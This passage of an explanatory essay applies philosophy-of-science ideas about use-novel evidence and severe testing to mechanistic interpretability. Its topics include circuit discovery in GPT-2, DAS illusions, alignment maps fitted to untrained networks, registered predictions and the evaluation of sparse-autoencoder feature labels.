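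Evidence can be use-novel even if it was known before the theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Einstein knew this when he completed general relativity in 1915, but his theory has no adjustable constant that he could have set to match it, so the anomaly still supports the theory.

New evidence is not always use-novel. If researchers write new prompts, find that their circuit fails on some of them and add heads until it passes, those prompts are no longer use-novel for the final circuit. Likewise, GPT-2 Small's success without its Name Movers is not use-novel for the 26-head IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues added the backup heads in response to that result.

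Alan Musgrave objected in 1974 that Zahar's criterion could give the same theory different support depending on how a scientist reached it. He preferred to ask whether the best existing rival also predicts the fact. This is close to Popper's requirement that the evidence be improbable given background knowledge. Readers can check it without knowing how anyone arrived at the hypothesis, but for the same reason the check doesn't reveal whether researchers tried thousands of circuits first.

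According to Worrall, evidence used to select a hypothesis can still give it some support. Suppose researchers assume that some small circuit performs a task and use a set of prompts to find it. Given that assumption, the prompts support the circuit they found over other small circuits. They give much less support to the assumption itself, because the search would have returned a circuit even if the assumption were false.

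Mayo argues that evidence used to build a hypothesis can also test it severely. A teacher who calculates a class's average exam score gets the hypothesis from the scores themselves, and if the average were different, the calculation would have shown it. Likewise, researchers can measure how much ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference on 500 prompts and report that number for those prompts. But a score that the search was bound to produce is not evidence of a mechanism.

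### The Mechanistic Validity argument

The Mechanistic Validity project, a website of criteria for assessing claims about networks, applies a related argument to the IOI circuit in *Case Study*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by patching and evaluated it by patching.
2. A circuit found by a method has been built to pass tests that use the same method.
3. Passing such tests confirms the circuit but does not corroborate it.
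4. Corroboration requires an independent method, such as identifying the circuit from the network's weights or from how it develops during training.

The history is only partly right. Wang and colleagues found the heads with path patching and scored the whole circuit with mean ablation, and both methods replace activations. But they also ran three tests that don't involve patching: they passed names through the Name Movers' weight matrices, examined attention on random tokens, and predicted which extra sentences would make the model err. *Case Study* counts the first of these as partial support from a second method, but not the other two.

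The second step is wrong because a circuit found with one method can still fail a test that uses the same method. Wang and colleagues used patching to invert the S-Inhibition Heads' signals, and the model could easily have kept scoring the right name higher. Their greedy search for damaging subsets used the same ablation as the faithfulness score, but the circuit did badly on it, so it can hardly have been built to pass that test. A test is lenient when it repeats the features that the search for the circuit exploited, such as the prompts, replacement activations and score. Changing one of these may be enough to make the test risky.

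The third step uses "confirmation" in its later sense, though the underlying concern for genuine tests is Popper's. The final step requires a new method, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a risky test. The signal inversion was risky even though it used no new method, and a test can use a new method without putting the hypothesis at risk.

Jordan McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* contains a clear case of the latter. McCann predicted how much each part of a small transformer mattered using integrated gradients, which add up the gradient of the output along a path between two activations. He then measured the effects by mean ablation. The predictions and measurements correlated at 0.9996, above his threshold of 0.99. But a theorem guarantees that the two are equal apart from numerical error, so they would have agreed whatever the parts did. McCann points this out and treats the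 result as a check on his software.

A second method is still useful when its errors are independent of the first's. If each method supports a wrong circuit 20% of the time, both will support it only 4% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they always err together. Two gradient-based methods, for instance, may both rely on the network responding almost linearly to a change in activation, and so give wrong results for the same components.

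The project has not yet shown how well independent methods agree on the IOI circuit. *Case Study* estimates an overlap of about 0.61 between the circuits that patching and weight analysis would identify, but notes elsewhere that nobody has reported a systematic comparison. The project also works through a hypothetical case in which a weight-based method picks 24 heads, 20 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. The two sets contain 30 distinct heads, so the overlap is 20/30, or 0.67. Random sets of those sizes would share only four or five of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, for an overlap of about 0.1. A measured overlap of 0.67 would therefore be a substantial success, but both of the project's figures are only illustrations.

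### Automated circuit discovery

The selection problem is easiest to see when software does the search. ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with every edge in the network and works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation passing along one edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The resulting circuit therefore consists of edges that were kept because replacing their activations changed the output enough.

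Testing every edge of a large model this way is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the score. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted prompts, because the gradient at a single point can give a misleading estimate. Researchers then average each edge's estimates over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges.

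In each case the search favours edges that preserve the model's performance, and a faithfulness score then measures how well the selected edges preserve it. The circuit can still score badly, because many deletions that are harmless one at a time may do serious damage together, and EAP's estimates may be wrong. A good score from a very small circuit shows that the behaviour doesn't need most of the network. But it is poor evidence that these particular edges are the mechanism, since the search would have chosen other edges if those had scored better.

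Held-out prompts remove one part of this advantage. In the example of 5,000 wrong circuits, a circuit that passed by luck has only the same 0.1% chance of passing again on an independent set. But if a wrong circuit passes because the metric ignores its errors, or because the replacement activations happen to carry the answer, the test will have the same flaw on new prompts from the same templates. Held-out prompts also do not help to choose between circuits that all reproduce the behaviour.

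Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the selected circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They ran EAP-IG on three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one experiment they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and reran the whole search on each. In others they generated new prompts or paraphrased the original ones. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

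| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The rows are not strictly comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Still, the resampling result shows that a single run of the search gives an unreliable list of edges. The circuits that the search produced also often disagreed with the model.

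Part of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured edges' effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the effect of a typical edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but an edge near the cutoff can still move in or out of the circuit.

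The search settings mattered even more. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration returned 28 edges and another returned 10, with circuit errors of 19% and 20%. Their overlap was 0.086, which for circuits of these sizes means three shared edges out of 35 distinct ones. On IOI the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14, but those circuits were wrong on roughly 70% of prompts or more, so they were poor candidates. The greater-than result is more troubling because two nearly separate sets of edges performed about equally well.

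Different edges may still carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for circuits that copy repeated sequences. Méloux and colleagues also note that their overlap measure counts minor edges as heavily as important ones, so the changing circuits could share a stable core. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. This requirement is useful for claims about particular edges, but meeting it would not show that those claims are true, since a biased method can choose the same wrong edges every time.

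### Learned directions and dormant pathways

Some searches choose a direction in activation space instead of a set of edges. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that copying only the activation along it from one prompt to another changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a patch can succeed through a route that the network does not normally use, so success does not by itself show that the direction normally carries the relevant information.

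Makelov and colleagues' toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second. The output is therefore $x$, and it comes entirely from the third activation. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it is always zero, though it would change the output if it weren't.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two activations equally, changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output from 1 to 5. The patch uses the difference in the first activation to switch on the second and leaves the third unchanged, but the output is the same as if the patch had replaced the signal.

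The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search the MLP in layer 8 for the position signal that the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Movers. This MLP lies between the two groups of heads but, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. The researchers scored each patch by the share of the logit difference it removed. A score of 100% means the model no longer favours either name on average, and a negative score means the patch strengthened the right answer.

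| What the patch copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part has no effect on the MLP's output, because the next weight matrix maps it to zero. Removing it should make little difference if the direction represents the signal the network uses. In the MLP, removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect, as expected if the patch works through a dormant pathway. In the residual stream, the patch kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as a genuine success.

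Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so the proposed check may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

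The first objection is somewhat persuasive for the toy network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the network's hidden coordinates can make the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components. The main alternative to a dormant pathway is that every MLP between two communicating heads contains a pair of real signals that happen to cancel, which they think is implausible.

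In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain much of the dispute without deciding which directions are real. They proved that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the learned direction scored 46.7% and patching the whole activation scored −8%, so the rest should account for about −55%. A method that rewards larger effects will select parts whose effects the rest normally cancels.

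Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the training objective of DAS. Just before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS with its usual objective, which rewards ever larger effects, exceeded this full effect on almost all tasks, and had three times the effect in one small model that classified film reviews. When they trained DAS to match the full effect instead, the results came close to it across fourteen models. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective.

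This supports Wu and colleagues' suspicion of the training procedure, but also the original warning that a successful patch may not reveal what the network normally does. Comparing each learned direction with a patch of the whole activation is an easy safeguard. By that standard, even the successful direction in the residual stream has an inflated effect (140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole activation), though it may still be in the right place. The comparison cannot catch every error, because in the toy network the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole activation, and only inspecting the route the effect takes shows the difference.

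### Alignment maps that fit untrained networks

DAS normally looks for linear directions. A more flexible search can use any reversible transformation, called an alignment map. It transforms the activations, swaps some of the transformed values between inputs, and reverses the transformation. Researchers train the map to make each swap change the network's output the way the corresponding swap would change a proposed algorithm's output. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

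Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, with no limit on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for it. The proof makes fairly weak assumptions, mainly that each layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that would produce it. The map can then compute the algorithm's answer and select an activation that produces it, even though the hypothesis attributes that computation to the network.

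Their experiments went beyond the theorem by using networks that cannot do the task. One task is to tell whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation, equal or unequal, so guessing is right about half the time. With a powerful map, a randomly initialised network reached more than 80% accuracy in the best of five runs. For IOI, Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm that records the order of the names and picks the answer from that order. They aligned this algorithm with untrained Pythia language models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with 100% accuracy.

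These scores came from held-out prompts, so splitting the data into training and test sets did not reveal the problem. But accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. Held-out data is useful here only if it differs from the training data in something the map relies on.

Passing a test that an untrained network also passes provides almost no corroboration. Despite the theorem, not every actual search is this lenient. Accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one input stayed near 50% even with the flexible map, although the researchers suspect a larger map would have succeeded. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability.

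Requiring a linear map therefore makes the test riskier, but only on the assumption that the network represents the relevant information linearly. If researchers allow non-linear maps, they need another limit on the map's power, and Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to set one. Running the whole search on an untrained network with the same architecture at least shows whether the chosen limit is far too loose.

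### Predictions registered before the data

Registering a prediction means recording the hypothesis, the measurement and the passing score before seeing the test data. This prevents researchers from choosing a test because they already know the circuit passes it.

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* combines registration with intervention in a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on networks that were not used to form the hypothesis. They then intervene on the proposed mechanism, with controls. Finally, without readjusting anything, they test whether the claim holds under different conditions. Bugaud applied the procedure to small recurrent networks, testing a hypothesis about internal dimensions that do not vary with the input.

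The prediction separated positive from negative cases among 300 new networks with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Altering the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, which is good evidence that the tests carried some risk of failure. But the claim concerned a whole population of networks, so Bugaud could always train more. GPT-2 Small is a single network, so fresh evidence for a hypothesis about it has to come from new inputs or new interventions.

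*Polymorphism Is Rotation* shows how fixed thresholds help and how they can fail to help. McCann trained a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets and set thresholds for four tests of a description of how it worked. Within that one network, the description could not fail three of the tests. One compared its weights with the network's, which had to match perfectly because the description consisted of the trained weights with roles attached. The other two compared integrated gradients with mean ablation. The fourth test required the average divergence between the description's outputs and the network's to be below 0.0001. It was 0.000174, which McCann reported as a near miss.

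That test could at least detect a wrong description. When McCann damaged the part of the network that outputs nesting depth, the divergence became 977 times as large. The other thresholds also became risky tests when he used one network's description to predict the effects of components in four separately trained networks. Correlations between predicted and measured effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, far below 0.99, and the weights did not match either. These failures led McCann to propose that the networks compute the same function in rotated internal coordinates.

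McCann kept his threshold of 0.99 but changed how he calculated the predictions. He had planned to use attribution patching, but switched to integrated gradients when its predictions fell far short of the threshold. He had technical reasons for the switch and explains it openly, but integrated gradients were bound to pass. A registration therefore has to cover how researchers will calculate the prediction as well as the score it must reach.

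Other recent work is stricter about this. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in language models' mathematics, fixes the data split, layers, method and six numerical predictions for each model before looking at any held-out results. It allows each prediction one attempt and reports the misses. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists its registered predictions as passed, failed or impossible to score, so that nobody can later count a broken measurement as a success. It also sets aside three trained networks that nobody has evaluated.

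Selection can still happen before registration. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) compares two interventions on models that use tools. The researchers used development data to choose where and how strongly to intervene, then ran a sealed evaluation once. They had already dropped one candidate setting because the two interventions ranked in the opposite order there. They disclose this and limit their claims to the chosen setting. The sealed result can be a severe test of a claim about that setting, but it cannot show that the same ranking holds in general.

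### AI agents that test their own explanations

An AI agent can propose and discard explanations far faster than a person, so it can also produce selection effects faster. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes HyVE, an agent that works through a circuit one component at a time. It observes the component, states a hypothesis, plans an intervention to test it, and writes and runs the code. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. If no hypothesis passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

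The agent designs its own tests, so a hypothesis may survive only because the test was weak. Ayan Antik Khan and colleagues, who built HyVE, therefore had two people judge whether each planned experiment could support or refute the hypothesis, regardless of whether the hypothesis was true. A plan scored 0 if it did not test the hypothesis, 1 if it tested it indirectly or in part, and 2 if it tested it fully. In one case that scored 1, the agent claimed that a component gathered information from earlier words to detect spam, but the planned ablation did not test whether the component gathered that information.

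They also ran three of the models on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model.

| Model running the agent | Average plan score (0–2) | Code that ran without error | Llama components explained correctly / partly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 8 / 2 / 0 |
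| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | Not run |

The plan scores come from only 17 components, so small differences between models mean little. All four models are also out of date, and current agents may plan better tests. But the results distinguish planning experiments from running them, which a single accuracy figure would not. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments but often failed to run them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its code reliably but planned weaker experiments.

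An agent can explain a circuit correctly without testing the explanation. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without requiring it to follow HyVE's steps. It identified the overall task as accurately as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the answer from examples without loading the network.

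Guessing from examples often works on these simple circuits. It worked less well on the Llama circuit, because some of that circuit's components carry signals that correlate with the answer but have little effect on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations had received the highest ratings on the constructed circuits, but here it often mistook those signals for causes and explained seven of the ten components wrongly.

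## Feature labels and the examples that support them

A circuit built from learned features usually comes with a short description of each feature, such as "days of the week". This label is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. Researchers typically write it to fit the inputs that activate the feature most.

### From strong activations to a label

To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large body of text, record how active the feature is on each token, and collect the passages where it is most active. A person or a language model then names what these passages have in common. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, labels features this way but treats the labels as aids to reading rather than as ground truth.

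Language models make labelling features cheap. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded activations on 10 million tokens of text. To label each feature, they showed 40 short passages with the active tokens highlighted to Llama 3.1 70B. They estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200.

The passages are therefore not use-novel for the label, and they are also one-sided. Every passage activates the feature, so none can show a case where the property is present but the feature is inactive, just as looking only at white birds can't turn up a counterexample to "All swans are white."

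### What a label forbids

Read strictly, a label claims that the feature is active on an input if and only if the input has a certain property. This forbids two kinds of result:

- Activation without the property: a "days of the week" feature is active on text that mentions no day.
- The property without activation: the feature is silent on "Thursday".

The strongest activations provide some evidence about whether a feature activates on text without the labeled property, but none about whether it fails to activate on text with the property. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on top examples were often concise and specific but did not cover the feature's weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all strengths sometimes gave labels too broad to be meaningful. A broader label covers more text, so fewer activations fall outside it, but there is also more text on which the feature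 can fail to activate as the label predicts.

*SAEExplainer* (2026), a project that trains a model to write labels, gives two examples. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to match that description did not activate it. Texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature had the existing label "third-person singular verbs", but texts written from that label also failed to activate it. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label was true of the trigger but far too broad.

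### How automated scoring works

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. They scored each label by simulation:

1. Give a language model the label and some passages, but not the neuron's activations.
2. Have it predict how active the neuron is on each token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

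Paulo and colleagues introduced methods that require less compute. In detection, the scoring model is given whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Another approach is to generate new texts from the label and measure whether they activate the feature, as *SAEExplainer* does.

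| Method | Activation without the property | Property without activation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Caught mainly among the strongest activations | Rarely caught |
| Detection | Caught at any strength the sample includes | Caught only if the sample includes silent passages with the property |
| Fuzzing | Caught for individual tokens | Caught only if the scorer sees silent tokens with the property |
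| Generating texts from the label | Not tested | Caught directly |

Detection and fuzzing also differ in how exact the label has to be. Detection doesn't require the scorer to find the right token, so a label can score well just by describing the right kind of passage. Fuzzing can give a high score to a label that names the right word but misses the context the feature requires.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show why simulation rarely catches a label that covers text on which the neuron is inactive. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on five passages with very strong activations and five random ones, so the mistake can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least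 one of the five does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. A label that is wrong about half of what it covers could therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time. Using 50 random passages would raise the chance of including "2001" to only about 5%. By Mayo's criterion, even a high score is hardly any evidence that the label is free of this error.

The choice of passages also affects the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its labels on random passages only, and the scores fell considerably. The learned features still scored higher than the baselines, so their advantage did not come only from scoring the strongest activations.

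Automated scores are quite repeatable when the procedure stays the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one sparse autoencoder five times with different random samples and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. A gap of 0.016 between two autoencoders is therefore probably not noise. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores, so results from different pipelines are hard to compare.

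Repeatability also doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. Chanin checked several other benchmarks on artificial activations made from known features, but this method doesn't work for automated labelling scores because the artificial features have no meaning to describe.

### Labels that changed with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's label can depend on which texts researchers search. They ran four collections of sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron they sampled. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, while those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described past events. The top sentences from a collection of novels described people taking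 out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Each of these three collections would have suggested a clear label that either of the other two would have counted against.

Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. But they also found patterns in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions in activation space. A theme shared by a neuron's top-activating sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning.

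Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to come from a cluster with a common theme, and the theme differs between collections. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

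Later researchers responded by drawing examples from more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses top examples from at least two parts of a mixed collection, but acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Sparse autoencoders have not removed the problem either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites a refusal feature that researchers identified in chat-formatted data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

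### Neuron labels that failed both tests

Huang and colleagues tested labels for both kinds of error. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8 in the project by Bills and colleagues. To check whether neurons stayed inactive on text that fit their labels, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. The neurons were active on only 64% of these on average. To check for activation on text that didn't fit, they searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron, and only 50% of it fit the label.

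One neuron labelled "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Labels with higher simulation scores did no better on the new tests (the correlation was −0.1). However, every label in the sample had a high score, which makes a correlation harder to find.

The causal test used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". The researchers replaced one neuron's activation with its activation from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the model's answer should have changed to match. The researchers found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

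This result is evidence against the claim that one neuron carries the concept by itself, but not against the claim that it contributes. Huang and colleagues also used groups of neurons with similar labels to predict where a concept occurs. A classifier trained on 16 of these neurons scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one trained on 16 random neurons scored 0.69, so much of the information was evidently spread across the layer. Partly for this reason, many researchers now label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

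### Untrained networks as a control

A label can be accurate even though it describes nothing the network learned. Researchers check for this by repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. In interpretability research this control goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried saliency methods on networks with randomised weights. A score that a random network can match does not corroborate a claim about what training produced, and the same is true of alignment maps that fit untrained networks.

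Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. They compared Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to versions of the same models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing. For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. When they instead replaced the trained model's word vectors with fresh noise at every token, the scores fell to near chance, so the test could detect some failures.

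Most features of the random networks seem to have been very simple. One was active on the word "papers", and its label correctly described that word. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can recover this information. Such labels are correct, but their scores don't show that the network learned a concept.

Some of the labels also ruled out almost nothing. For example, a feature active on the letters "lat" received a label that began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts".

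To find a difference between trained and random networks, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many words while still fitting their labels. The random models' features did not become more complex with depth. Claiming that a feature represents an abstract concept is riskier than claiming that its label is accurate, because random networks are much less likely to pass a test of abstractness.

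Despite these findings, sparse autoencoders may learn more from trained networks than from random ones, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They note that Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in label scores between trained and random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues' own smallest models also showed a gap. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that the random control is harder to outperform in language than in chess, because individual words are already rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

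#### Testing against many random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the control into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that seemed to respond to pictures of people. The proposed test repeats the analysis on $B$ random networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one:

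$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, simple models trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still carry information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the word vectors.

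Probes for the location of named places, by contrast, passed the test in the last layers of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the vectors had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the word vectors, and their advantage over probes on the random layers was far larger than chance would explain.

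#### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values. In a milder version, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. Their headline comparison gives these scores:

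| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept in a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These autoencoders are only partly random. On most measures, the milder version matched the trained autoencoder most closely. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each direction and its starting point, so a direction could turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves room for some learning. The stricter versions often did worse. Fact editing scored 0.57 to 0.62 when the directions were completely fixed, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained autoencoder. When random weights determined when each feature was active, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7.

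The comparison still shows that features can reach a label score of 0.87 without being freely learned. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They suggest that an autoencoder that clearly beat their baselines would provide stronger evidence.

### "Reasoning" features and their counterexamples

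Researchers often call a feature a "reasoning feature" if it is more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this label survives deliberate attempts to refute it. They selected the 100 features with the largest differences in activity in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

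They first inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into ordinary web text. If the feature tracks reasoning, this should have little effect on its activation. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became measurably more active. This range includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by the insertion method that affected it most. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect, defined as a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

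They then took 248 of the features that had passed this test and had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. The model proposed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of text, one for each error a label can make:

- Text without reasoning, which counted if it raised the feature above half of its maximum activation on the reasoning data.
- Paraphrases of reasoning text, which counted if they lowered the feature to less than 5% of that maximum.

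None of the 248 features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This test is strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Running it on features known to fit their labels would show how often it rejects good labels. The counterexamples still count against the label "reasoning", which implies that the feature should not depend on wording. A narrower label, such as "phrases that introduce a solution", might be consistent with many of them. Ma and colleagues also leave open whether models represent reasoning across many features.

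They offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour such phrases. Suppose that activations on reasoning text combine one fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with variation spread over $k-1$ other dimensions. Training a sparse autoencoder penalises the use of many small activations. In their simplified model, the expected share of the variation that the features retain is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

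where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $b$ the size of the variation. If $u$ is 1, the limit is 48%. Spreading the same variation over nine times as many dimensions raises $u$ to 3 and lowers the limit to 0.3%. The single cue is much easier to retain, so a feature may separate reasoning from other text by detecting only the cue.

### What steering adds

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs and observing how the output changes. This tests the feature's effect on the output, which activating passages cannot establish, however many there are. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, though no simple description fitted the inputs that activated it. A label for what activates a feature can be right when a label for what the feature causes is wrong, and vice versa.

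The strength of the steering also matters, because strong enough steering can make a model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt, and that effect is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at strengths that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

Even a clear effect may not distinguish a correct label from a wrong one. Suppose a feature detects the word "wait" but is labeled "reconsidering an answer". Strengthening it may make the model write "wait" more often, which will make the text look more reflective and is consistent with both labels. When Ma and colleagues strengthened three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on a science benchmark fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. This drop doesn't support the reasoning label, but it is only weak evidence against it, because strong steering can also damage a model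 in unrelated ways.

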